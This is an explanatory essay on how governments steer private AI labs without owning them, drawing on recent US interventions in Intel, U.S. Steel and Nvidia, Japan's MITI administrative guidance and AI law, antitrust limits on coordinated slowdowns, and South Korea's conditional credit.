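# Can states steer private AI labs toward safety without owning them?

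## What it means to steer a company the state does not own

Governments often want private companies to do things that the companies would not do on their own. A state can buy or seize a company and give the orders itself. More often it uses a lever, meaning something it can give, withhold or impose, such as a contract, a license, a subsidized loan, a stop order or sometimes only a phone call from a minister. Steering means using levers to change a company's decisions while its owners keep their shares and its managers keep their jobs.

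AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. Their owners are mostly private investors. Officials in several countries fear that such models could help people break into computer networks or build biological weapons, and some also fear that developers will lose control of later models. These officials want to influence three kinds of decisions that labs make. The first concerns safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests or the security around a model's files. The second concerns testing, including what to check a model for, how thoroughly to check, and whether outsiders may test it too. The third concerns deployment, which covers when to release a model, who gets access and on what terms.

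### Ownership and control

Shares carry a claim on profits and a vote, and a shareholder with enough votes chooses the directors, who choose the managers. A government can have narrower control over a particular decision without owning anything, as a city does when it refuses a permit for a tower. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* applies this distinction to AI. It focuses on who has custody of a model, who may use it and who makes the final decision on its release, and it treats seizing a company as the most extreme of a wide range of measures.

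Recent American cases show how much owning a company can differ from steering it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (December 1, 2026) counted companies. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, counted deals and reported 49 investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025. That tally came from a tracker kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. An earlier edition of the tracker, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion.

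The largest well-known stake gave the government almost no control. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel announced that the US government would buy 9.9 percent of its stock for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gave up its right to claw back $2.2 billion in earlier grants. In one respect the deal left the government with less leverage over Intel than before, because it gave up the conditions attached to the grants when it took shares instead.

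President Trump had earlier called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, then dropped the demand after the two met. According to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025), Trump said Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the administration obtained a golden share, a very small state shareholding that carries special rights. Chinese state bodies hold similar shares in some internet companies. The U.S. Steel share lets the government name one independent director and veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad and closing or idling existing plants. In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City works in Illinois but keep paying the workers. Commerce Secretary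 Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive and said he would not allow it, and the company reversed course within days, Fortune (2025) reported. The White House told reporters that it had blocked the plan by threatening to use the golden share, according to the trade publication TTNews. The government also holds a tenth of Intel's stock, but the terms of that holding would not have let it block such a decision.

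The government has no stake in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026 after revelations about personal conduct, and the board's chair said the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Eleven days later, after a weekend of lobbying by Trump, Vice President JD Vance and other officials, the board voted unanimously to rehire Huang. Osmonbekov reports that Trump said he had assured the directors that the administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities law if they did so. Nvidia acknowledged that its board had relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government", as quoted by Mollman in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Choosing the chief executive is a core power of ownership, so this case falls outside steering in the strict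 sense. It also shows that a board has little protection from government pressure even when the state owns no shares. The government may still take a stake. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse" By Stepping In*, reports that White House officials described the idea as serious, though nobody had proposed terms.

In the summer of 2026, government stakes in the AI labs were still only under discussion. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). By July, OpenAI was in early talks about handing over 5 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's chief executive,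 Sam Altman, wanted the other leading labs to do the same. Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic had discussed a stake with the government. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that it had not, while the think tank R Street cites reports of preliminary discussions between officials and both OpenAI and Anthropic.

No one gave safety as the reason for these proposals. Altman spoke of letting the public share in AI's profits. In the CFR podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, host Sebastian Mallaby suspected that the motive was to reassure investors, by having the government as a shareholder, before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The episode also describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, with voting shares and board seats for the government.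 That would be ownership in the full sense. A 5 percent stake alone would be closer to the Intel deal, and it would give the state a financial interest in the lab selling more, sooner.

Sandler notes in *State Capitalism in America* that scholars usually sort states into majority owners, who run the firm, and minority shareholders, who are mostly passive. Sandler thinks current American practice fits neither description because the government holds small stakes but behaves like an activist investor. The cases above suggest it can do so because its leverage need not come from shares. Its leverage over Intel came from unpaid grants and a public call for a resignation, and over Nvidia from open questions about law enforcement. The U.S. Steel case is the only one in which it came from a share, through the veto written into it.

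### When compliance pays

A firm that cares only about cost will comply with a request when complying costs less than the loss it should expect from refusing:

C < p × L

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the state notices a refusal and punishes it, and L is what the state can take away.

Suppose officials ask a lab to hold back a model for extra testing. In this invented example, the delay would cost the lab $50 million in sales, and refusing would put a $200 million government contract at risk. Let p be the probability that the lab loses the contract if it refuses. If p is 0.1, the expected loss from refusing is 0.1 × $200 million, or $20 million, so the lab releases on schedule. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is $100 million, so the lab waits. Waiting becomes the better choice once p exceeds 50/200, or 0.25. A state that can't raise p above 0.1 could get the same result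 with a bigger threat, but the contract would have to be worth more than $500 million. It may well be cheaper to raise p by hiring people who can tell whether a lab has complied.

The probability p is the chance that the state notices a refusal multiplied by the chance that it then acts on it. If officials would notice half of refusals and act on half of those they noticed, p would be 0.25, and the lab in the example would be indifferent between complying and refusing.

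The first half of p varies a great deal across the three kinds of lab decision. Anyone can see whether a lab has released a model, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the lab made a real effort to test it or how well the lab secures its files. The same contract might therefore be enough to persuade a lab to delay a release but far too small to persuade it to adopt a safeguard.

The second half depends on how much the punishment hurts the state. An agency that relies on a lab's model will hesitate to cut the lab off. Owning shares adds to the hesitation, because a government with 10 percent of a company bears about a tenth of any fall in value it causes. Mallaby raises a version of this worry in CFR's podcast, that a government might help a company because it owns part of it, even against the national interest.

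A single threat can also enforce only a limited number of requests. If refusing carries a 50% chance (p = 0.5) of losing the $200 million contract, the company's expected loss is $100 million. That is more than the cost of obeying one $50 million request, but equal to the cost of obeying two.

The inequality leaves out several things that matter to real firms. One is reputation, which can push either way, since open defiance may attract some customers and employees and frighten off others. Another is conviction. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. If a firm would rather lose a contract than cross such a line, its C can't be calculated in financial terms. Firms can also move staff or operations abroad, and their customers can leave even if the firms stay. The Cairo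 Review warns that each increase in Washington's discretion over American models makes freely downloadable Chinese ones more attractive.

Courts are the last omission, and perhaps the largest for the United States. A judge who blocks a punishment lowers p toward zero, and a firm that expects to win in court can ignore even a large threat. Some of the government's newer levers have a weak legal basis. Sandler argues that the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments have no explicit authority to buy shares in listed companies, and points to a filing in which the mining company MP Materials warned investors that a court or a later government might find its deal with the Defense Department void. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake argue that only Congress can authorize such a purchase.

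### The soft nationalization debate

Some researchers expect the US government to gain control over the leading labs gradually, through reporting duties, security rules, limits on who may buy access, defense contracts and a say over computing power. They call this soft nationalization, and they expect the government to take over a company outright only if all of these measures fail. Their reasons are mostly practical. Several labs are closely tied to some of the largest companies in the world, and a seizure would bring years of argument over compensation, liability and the Constitution. Officials also care most about particular uses, such as cyberattacks and weapons, which they can govern without owning the company.

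An essay in the Cairo Review describes a likely order of events. The first stage is visibility, in which the state learns what the labs are training and how the models perform in tests. The second is conditional permission, in which officials gain a say over certain training runs, releases and users. The third is operational integration, in which labs run classified projects and the military depends on their models. According to the essay, this process has already begun in the United States, and outright nationalization remains an option in a crisis. That crisis could be a model with alarming abilities, a major advance that officials learned about too late, a military that could no longer do without a private firm's system, or a Chinese breakthrough.

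The prediction depends heavily on officials staying only moderately worried. If they came to believe that one company's next model could decide a war, or escape anyone's control, the legal and financial obstacles might do little to stop them from taking ownership. American history gives some support to that doubt, because the government has taken ownership in emergencies before. CFR's hosts recall that it commandeered whole industries in the Second World War, and that after the 2008 financial crash it owned about 92 percent of the insurer AIG and 60 percent of General Motors. It had sold both stakes by about 2013. However, AIG and General Motors were failing and wanted rescue.

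R Street, which favors free markets, opposes this whole approach. It uses "soft" nationalization differently from the researchers, to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, but its objections apply to more than shared ownership. It argues that officials who co-own AI companies will have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and that firms will then compete for official favor instead of customers. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set US airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help fix the board, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers. R Street also argues that political direction would lose the United States its lead over China. Its greatest concern is speech, because officials who can keep a steel plant open with a phone call could also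 change what a chatbot tells people about a war or an election.

The point about speech is strong, and it applies to safety levers as much as to shares. The government can use the same threat to delay a dangerous model or one that embarrasses the president, because C < p × L does not depend on whether the request is a good one. R Street is less convincing when it treats state ownership as the main source of the danger, since the government owned none of Nvidia when it talked the board into changing chief executives. R Street's preferred remedies, broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, are also levers, but unlike the phone call to U.S. Steel, they bind all firms alike and a court can review them. Sandler has more sympathy for an active state but reaches a similar position, asking that Congress write down what the government may do to individual firms before the government takes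 any more such action.

### What the older cases can teach

States steered private companies long before AI labs existed. In a developmental state, officials direct private firms toward national economic goals, as they did in Japan and South Korea in the decades after the Second World War. This differs from Soviet-style planning, where the state owned the factories, and from ordinary regulation, where officials set limits and let firms choose their own aims within them.

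The sociologist Peter Evans asked why some states did this well while others only enriched ministers' friends. His answer was embedded autonomy, which means that officials must be close enough to firms to know what the firms are doing and independent enough to refuse them. These two conditions match the two parts of p. Closeness lets officials notice when a firm has ignored them, and independence makes it believable that they will act. Officials who are close to firms but not independent of them tend to become the industry's advocates.

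Japan's industry ministry often relied on requests with no legal force, and much of the contact between governments and AI labs works the same way. South Korea tied cheap credit to results and could withdraw it. China steers AI labs today, mostly without owning them. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has so many other instruments that it seldom needs formal seizure, and that its harder problem is using those instruments without driving off the engineers who make the labs worth steering. US defense purchasing is a case of monopsony, a market in which one buyer is so large that it can set the terms. It operates under the same laws, and partly through the same offices, that now deal with OpenAI and Anthropic.

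The comparison is seriously limited because these states mostly wanted growth or weapons, and seldom safety. A Korean exporter grew richer by meeting its target, whereas a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival. Results were also easier to check. Officials could count exports and see whether a missile hit its target, but nobody can count the disasters that a safeguard prevented. The success of South Korea and Japan is good evidence that a state can steer private firms, but much weaker evidence that it can steer them toward safety. The recent American interventions have the same limit, since they concerned jobs, chip supply and one executive's post.

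### What counts as evidence

Statements by officials or companies that a lever worked are weak evidence by themselves, because officials like to take credit and companies like to look cooperative. Better evidence starts with a dated change in the firm's behavior after the state acted. It also needs a plausible reason to think the firm would not have changed anyway. A lab that publishes its safety tests a week after a minister asks for them may have scheduled the publication months earlier. The best evidence includes a comparison with a similar firm that nobody pressed. If three labs postpone a release in the same month and the government had contacted only one of them, government pressure probably explains little of the delay.

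The Granite City case is strong on the first two counts. U.S. Steel had announced its plan, it reversed course within days of the call, and the White House described its threat openly. But there is no steelmaker that avoided such pressure to compare it with. Nvidia's reversal is just as easy to date, but its cause is less clear. The share price had been falling while Huang was out, and Trump himself said the fall had helped his case. The directors might have called Huang back even if Washington had not intervened.

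## Informal instructions: how Japan's industry ministry directed private firms

Between the 1950s and the 1970s, officials at Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) often told private companies how much to produce, when to build new plants and which rivals to merge with. In most cases no law required the companies to comply. The Japanese term for this is *gyōsei shidō*, or administrative guidance.

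Chalmers Johnson argued in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) that MITI's contribution was essential to understanding both the speed and the form of Japan's growth. The book made the ministry famous abroad and gave scholars the idea of the developmental state. Miwa and Ramseyer replied in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (2002) that MITI could seldom force a reluctant firm to do anything. Much of the disagreement is about what the ministry could take away from a company that refused to comply.

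### How guidance worked

In the usual account, guidance began when officials in the bureau for an industry, such as steel, met the firms through their trade association and learned about their orders, inventories and building plans. The officials and firms agreed on a target, such as a cut in every firm's output. The ministry then asked each firm to meet its share.

If a firm refused, officials could point out that it would soon need something else from them. Until the early 1960s, a Japanese company that wanted foreign machinery or raw materials usually needed permission to buy the foreign currency, and MITI had a large say in who received permission. The ministry also controlled some import quotas, licenses for foreign technology and permits for new oil refineries. Johnson, quoted by Miwa and Ramseyer, called the currency law "the single most important instrument of industrial guidance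 and control" that MITI ever had.

Linking two unrelated matters in this way can raise L in the compliance condition, C < p × L. MITI had no legal penalty for overproducing steel, so without the link L was close to zero. If a steelmaker believed it would lose imported coal by overproducing, L became the value of that coal.

Retiring officials often took senior posts in companies they had supervised, a custom called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". They could pass messages between the ministry and the firm, which helped the ministry know what the firm was doing. But officials who hope to join a company after they retire have a reason not to anger it, a problem that later affected Japan's nuclear regulator.

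Firms also had a reason to want guidance. A steelmaker facing weak demand would like its rivals to cut output, but antitrust law forbids them to agree on this privately. According to the law article *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, cartels became widely legal or tolerated after the American occupation ended in 1952, through changes to the antitrust law, special statutes and administrative guidance. For a firm that wanted the cartel anyway, C was negative. It would have followed the ministry's request without any threat, so its obedience is very weak evidence of MITI's power.

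### Sumitomo Metals and the coking coal

The best test of MITI's informal instructions is Sumitomo Metals, which openly refused to follow them. In 1965 demand for steel fell, and in July the six largest steelmakers agreed to hold output to 90 percent of its rate from October 1964 to March 1965. A private deal would not be binding and could bring criminal charges, so they asked MITI to endorse it. Sumitomo reluctantly went along at first. It had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than the others, and it wanted exports excluded from the quotas.

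In November Sumitomo announced that it would stop cooperating. MITI's vice-minister, Shigeru Sahashi, answered on November 19 that the ministry would limit the company's imports of coking coal, which steelmakers burn in blast furnaces. Sumitomo said it would sue.

Most Western books report that Sumitomo then gave in. The legal scholar Frank Upham wrote that Sumitomo's president had to visit the other steelmakers one by one and promise good behavior. Johnson also wrote that MITI won, though he noted that Sumitomo got a larger export quota. Miwa and Ramseyer read the newspapers of the time and concluded that Sumitomo had won.

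The threat was weak from the start, by their arithmetic. Sumitomo had two months' coal in reserve and planned to produce about 10 percent more than its quota. If MITI gave it only enough coal for the quota, each month of extra production would use up a tenth of a month's supply, and the reserve would last 20 months. To exhaust it in six months, MITI would have had to cut the coal by a third. Even then, Sumitomo could have imported pig iron, which needed no permit. MITI in fact allotted the company all the coal it needed for its quota.

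The two sides settled in mid-January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its limit by 88,000 tons in the last quarter of 1965, but it had exported 55,000 of them. The industry did not count the exports, so it cut Sumitomo's next quota by only 33,000 tons. That August, with demand recovering, Sumitomo announced that it would ignore any limits after September. MITI ended them at the end of August, a month early.

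This evidence fits a Sumitomo victory much better than a surrender, although the victory was incomplete. Sumitomo accepted a limit on its domestic sales for several more months and gave back the 33,000 tons, and MITI never gave it coal for the extra steel. But within two months of publicly threatening Sumitomo, MITI conceded the company's main demand. The other five steelmakers followed the guidance, but they had requested it.

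In a similar case at about the same time, the oil refiner Idemitsu refused to follow production limits set by its trade association, and the association asked MITI to get it to comply. Officials pleaded and negotiated without threatening punishment, and by September 1966 they had dropped the limits.

### Honda and the bill that failed

MITI also tried to get its informal influence written into law. Its officials thought Japan had too many small carmakers to compete with General Motors and Ford, and wanted them to merge. In 1963 the government sent parliament a bill that would have helped the ministry consolidate chosen industries, including cars.

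Honda, then a motorcycle maker, expected the bill to shut newcomers out of the car industry, so it rushed its first small truck and first sports car to market in 1963 to count as a carmaker before the bill could take effect. Banks and business groups disliked the bill, and parliament never passed it. The government gave up in 1964, and Honda kept making cars.

MITI would hardly have needed the bill if it could have kept a determined newcomer out by asking. The episode also shows that announcing a restriction long before it takes effect can backfire, because the prospect of the law led Honda to do what officials were trying to prevent. An AI lab that expected strict licensing of new models next year would have a similar reason to release one this year.

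### Why the ministry lost its hold

MITI's threats depended on firms needing its permission to import, and that need shrank quickly. The share of Japan's imports by volume that were free of restrictions rose from 44 percent in 1960 to 92 percent in 1963. Coal imports were still restricted in 1965 mainly because the ruling party wanted votes in rural mining villages, so Sahashi was threatening Sumitomo with one of the few import controls MITI had left.

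This timing is also the main weakness in Miwa and Ramseyer's argument. They say the Japanese government never tried to steer investment, but their best evidence comes from the mid-1960s and later, after most of the controls had gone. In the 1950s a steelmaker or a chemical company had far more to lose by annoying the ministry, and Johnson's account may well be right about those years.

Even then, control over currency did not guarantee obedience. In the 1950s Japanese law banned spinning cotton on unregistered spindles, and MITI allocated currency for raw cotton according to how many registered spindles each firm had. Hundreds of tiny firms ignored the ban and bought cotton from others that had received an allocation. Officials who could watch six steelmakers could not police so many workshops, which by 1961 made nearly 15 percent of the industry's output.

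Some firms avoided state direction by turning down state support. The government's development bank lent cheaply to shipping companies in return for control over some of their decisions. Sanko Steamship announced in the mid-1950s that it would take no more government loans and raised its money privately. It grew faster than any of its rivals, and its market value rose from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973. Cheap credit gives a state little influence over companies that investors are eager to fund, such as the leading AI labs.

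Courts then made it risky for officials to tie their decisions to unrelated matters. In the late 1960s a Japanese group wanted to ship industrial equipment to trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai. MITI refused an export permit because Japan had an informal agreement with the United States and other allies to keep such equipment from communist countries. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled the refusal illegal because the law let MITI deny permits only for direct economic reasons, which did not include fear of American retaliation.

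Local governments also lost in court. The mayor of Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, was convicted of a crime for refusing water to a developer who would not donate to the local schools. In 1985 Japan's Supreme Court held that cities owed damages to developers whose permits they delayed to enforce guidance. When Sumitomo threatened to sue in 1965, nobody could have known that judges would rule this way, but by the late 1980s it would probably have won.

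### The oil cartel case

When Arab countries cut oil supplies in the early 1970s, Japanese refiners agreed to reduce output and fix prices. They worked out the details with MITI and relied on it to hold each of them to the deal. MITI had more legal authority over oil than over steel, because a 1962 law let it propose prices and advise refiners to cut output. The Fair Trade Commission, Japan's antitrust agency, challenged the cartel anyway, and prosecutors brought criminal charges.

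The Tokyo High Court convicted the companies in 1980. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, the judges held that the refiners could have ignored the advice because it was not binding, and that the refiners had come up with the plan themselves. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions, except those of two firms and one executive.

A request from MITI could protect firms in some circumstances, so Miwa and Ramseyer's conclusion that following its informal instructions was a crime is too strong. The Supreme Court said that a price agreement could be excused if firms made it in cooperation with lawful guidance. The guidance had to be necessary, use socially acceptable methods and respect the basic purpose of antitrust law. In a companion case about the output cuts, the High Court acquitted the refiners' trade association because MITI's involvement had led its officers to believe that the cuts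 were legal. However, the refiners did not learn when a request would protect them until years after they had acted.

Consumers sued the refiners too. Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that in two of the cases, the courts agreed that the companies had formed a cartel but refused to award damages, because the plaintiffs had not proved that OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, was not the cause of the price increases. A group of 343 Tokyo consumers settled out of court, and the companies paid part of the group's legal fees and made a donation.

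### Did the favored industries grow faster?

A ministry could persuade companies every time and still push them in a useless direction. The economists Richard Beason and David Weinstein tested this in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996). They compared the government loans, subsidies, tax relief and import protection that 13 sectors of Japanese industry received from 1955 to 1990. If officials had picked winners, the sectors with the most help should have grown fastest.

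Beason and Weinstein found that a disproportionate share of government help went to slow-growing sectors, and they found no evidence that it raised productivity. Mining grew slowly but got a great deal of help, while electrical machinery, the fastest-growing sector, got relatively little.

However, officials may have helped mining because it was in trouble. In that case, slow growth would have caused the support, and a comparison across sectors can't show how much faster mining would have declined without it. Data on broad sectors can also hide a success, such as one well-chosen product inside a large industry. Beason and Weinstein measured money and trade protection, which leaves out informal guidance such as a phone call from a bureau chief. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that Japanese subsidies built the growth industries, but weaker evidence against guidance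 itself. It has even less bearing on safety, since we would usually expect a safety request to slow a company down.

### Japan's AI law

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 relied on the same kind of request. Under Article 16, the government can gather information about AI, analyze cases where AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Article 7 calls on businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Neither article carries a penalty, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

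The day before the law passed, a member of parliament asked whether it would help against sexual images made with AI. The minister, Minoru Kiuchi, replied that where existing laws were hard to apply, officials would investigate and give guidance under Article 16, according to 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*.

Within months, users of Grok, an AI service from Elon Musk's company xAI, were making fake sexual images of real people on the social network X. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X Corp to make improvements immediately. On January 16, 2026, the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said that the company had not responded, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama reported that the government might issue guidance under the AI law if nothing improved. Such guidance would be another request to the company, though a somewhat more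 formal one.

Grok did change. Two days before Onoda spoke, xAI announced that it was stopping users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). But by then several other governments were already investigating, and Japan had not yet made its own request public. The Japanese request may have added a little pressure, but xAI would very likely have changed Grok without it.

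Officials were still using non-binding requests in 2026. In one set of guidelines, they urged AI companies to disclose how they collect training data, so that writers and artists could find out whether the companies had used their work. Amber V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that the public was skeptical because the companies did not have to comply.

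A Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the law on October 28, and one view recorded at its first meeting was that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and not in others. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a draft outline of November 18 stated that some companies had not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16, but did not name them.

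At its strongest, MITI had something every steelmaker needed. A foreign AI lab needs much less from the Cabinet Office, mainly access to Japanese customers, and the 2025 law gives the office no power to restrict that access. With so little behind an official's request, L is small, and a firm that dislikes the request can ignore it without having to sue.

The working group therefore proposed legally requiring providers of powerful AI that could be misused in cyberattacks or in biological, chemical or nuclear terrorism to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand further information, recommend changes and, if necessary, issue orders. The rules would also apply to foreign companies once people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. A government panel outlined a similar bill on November 27, apparently with providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic in mind,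 according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

The companies disagreed about how much the government should require. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and backed binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reporting. Google asked that developers face no duties before releasing a model and that incident reports be limited mostly to serious harm that had actually occurred in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules would burden only domestic firms if they did not reach foreign ones.

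Under the proposed penalties, a company would risk punishment for failing to report or for defying the government, but not simply for neglecting a safety measure. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports planned maximums of a 100 million yen fine (about $628,000) and a year in prison for individuals, along with inspections of companies whose safety measures look inadequate.

A fine of that size would not persuade a lab to accept a long delay. In the earlier invented example, postponing a model cost a lab $50 million in sales, so the lab would rather pay $628,000 even if punishment were certain. Writing an incident report costs far less, so the fine could be enough to make a lab file one. An executive may also care more about the prison term than the company does about the fine. Inspections would help by raising the chance that officials notice a refusal.

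### When rivals slow down together

A government could get the same safety delay with a much weaker threat if all the leading labs waited together, because much of the cost of a delay comes from customers who leave for a competitor. Suppose that $40 million of the $50 million in the example is business lost to rivals that did not wait. If all the leading labs waited, the delay would cost each one $10 million. With the same $200 million contract at stake, a lab would then comply once the chance of losing it passed 5 percent, instead of 25 percent.

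But competitors that agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver so labs could talk about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

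The subscribers would find it harder to prove an agreement than the oil refiners' customers did, because the refiners had negotiated a detailed plan through their trade association. Similar public statements by several executives are much weaker evidence, since each executive may hold the opinion independently. Proving damages could also be hard. A chatbot might have improved slowly because of a chip shortage or a failed training run, just as the price of Japanese oil might have been due to OPEC.

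A direct government request to AI labs would raise the central issue in the refiners' case, which the US Supreme Court addressed in 1940. It ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known about the program and approved, but the Court said such approval gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorized it. Labs that agreed on a pause after a call from the White House would be taking a serious legal risk, even if the White House had a good reason for calling.

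Who proposed the pause would matter too. Japan's steelmakers and refiners brought their plans to MITI because they stood to gain from them, and AI labs might gain from a slowdown because each could spend less on racing to train the next model. A judge would have good reason to ask whether the government's request was originally the labs' idea. An agreement to share test methods or warn one another about dangerous flaws would be easier to defend than one about release dates, because it would leave customers with the same choice of products.

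In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which in the US means a published statement of what the agencies consider legal. Such guidance could reassure a lab that wants to compare safety tests with a rival, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Only a statute could reliably protect labs from those suits.

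Officials can avoid much of the antitrust problem by approaching each lab separately, as they did when they asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 in June 2026. A lab that says yes on its own has made no agreement with its rivals, but it can't be sure they will wait too, so it may lose the full $50 million.

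## Support that depends on results: South Korea and the problem of measuring safety

Japan's industry ministry lost most of its influence over companies once they no longer needed its permission to import. South Korea's government controlled credit, which firms kept needing. It controlled the commercial banks from 1961 until the 1980s and lent cheaply to private companies that met its targets. This is conditional support, meaning credit, subsidies, land or computing power that a firm loses if it misses a target. It works only if officials can tell whether the firm has met the target, which is much easier for exports than for the safety of an AI model.

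### Cheap credit and export targets

General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in May 1961. A month later his government arrested leading businessmen as profiteers and threatened to confiscate their property. It let most of them off on condition that they build factories in basic industries and give the state shares in those factories, though few handed over the shares. That autumn it nationalized the banks. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden traces the later alliance between state and business to the deal with the businessmen.

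The government also decided who could borrow abroad and guaranteed the loans it approved. In *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, Choi and Levchenko (2021) calculate that firms paid about 1 percent a year on these loans after inflation. Unofficial lenders at home charged 30 to 40 percent when inflation averaged 14.5 percent. Between 1966 and 1972, exporters also got short-term credit at rates up to 17 percentage points lower than other borrowers paid, according to K-Developedia, an online archive on Korean development.

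Each year officials added up firms' export forecasts to set a national target. From 1965 Park chaired monthly meetings where ministers and executives compared results with the targets. The National's *Hands-on approach that quickly took Korea from poverty to prosperity* describes a room falling silent when Park asked, "Why didn't it meet the target?" The monthly figures raised p in the compliance condition, C < p × L, by making officials more likely to notice a failure. Control of the banks gave officials an easy way to act on it.

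Companies that did well got more loans and licenses to enter profitable industries. Badly run companies could lose everything. In the 1960s Shinjin sold more cars than Hyundai, but it went bankrupt in the 1970s after an oil crisis and the success of Hyundai's Pony. The government, as Shinjin's banker, transferred the company's holdings to the Daewoo group.

Many exporters disliked the targets. Amsden reprints a survey that asked 105 firms how their export targets had affected them. Of the 155 answers for 1976, 37 percent said that production had grown faster and 10 percent that the targets had made no difference. The other 53 percent described harm, such as lower profits or goods diverted from customers at home. The government threatened L, but it also lowered C by keeping out imports, which let the same firms make up for some of these losses by charging high prices in Korea.

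### What the loans achieved

In January 1973 Park announced a drive to build up heavy and chemical industries, including steel, shipbuilding, machinery and electronics. President Nixon had said that America's Asian allies would have to do more to defend themselves, and South Korea had no arms industry. Foreign lenders were skeptical. The World Bank had helped block an earlier steel mill, arguing that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. The drive ended after Park's assassination in 1979.

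Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the industries the drive targeted with other Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1973, so Lane used the untargeted industries to estimate how the targeted ones would have done without the drive. After 1973 the targeted industries' output was about 130 percent higher than this estimate in the most detailed data, and about 80 percent higher in a longer but coarser series. Their output per worker was more than 15 percent higher. The gap in output lasted after the subsidies stopped, and Lane found no sign that the drive had reduced investment in other industries. Lane doesn't count the drive's cost or estimate its effect on the whole economy.

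Choi and Levchenko followed individual firms for much longer. They collected contracts for government-approved foreign loans from Korea's national archives and found 369 loans to manufacturers from 1973 to 1979, worth an average of $51 million each in 2015 dollars. Because the drive favored the southeast, they compared the gap between heavy-industry firms and other firms there with the same gap elsewhere. A firm with twice as much subsidized credit had 8.3 percentage points more sales growth between 1982 and 2009, or about 0.3 points a year. Using a model of the economy, they estimated that Koreans' welfare would have been 3 to 4 percent lower without the drive. Most of that benefit comes from the assumption that firms grow more productive as they produce more, so it is less certain than the sales result.

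Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, agree that the targeted industries and regions grew faster. But they found no faster growth in total factor productivity, which measures output against all the labor and capital used, and they argue that too much of both went to the wrong plants, especially new ones. Lane's plant-level data are slightly more favorable, showing heavy-industry plants 0 to 6 percent more productive than others in the 1980s. There is therefore strong evidence that subsidized industries expanded, but mixed evidence that they became more efficient.

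None of these studies shows whether the conditions mattered or only the money. To find out, researchers would need to compare these firms with others that received the same loans without targets. Amsden compares Korea with countries such as Turkey and India, where governments gave subsidies without conditions and growth was slower, but those countries differed from Korea in many other ways.

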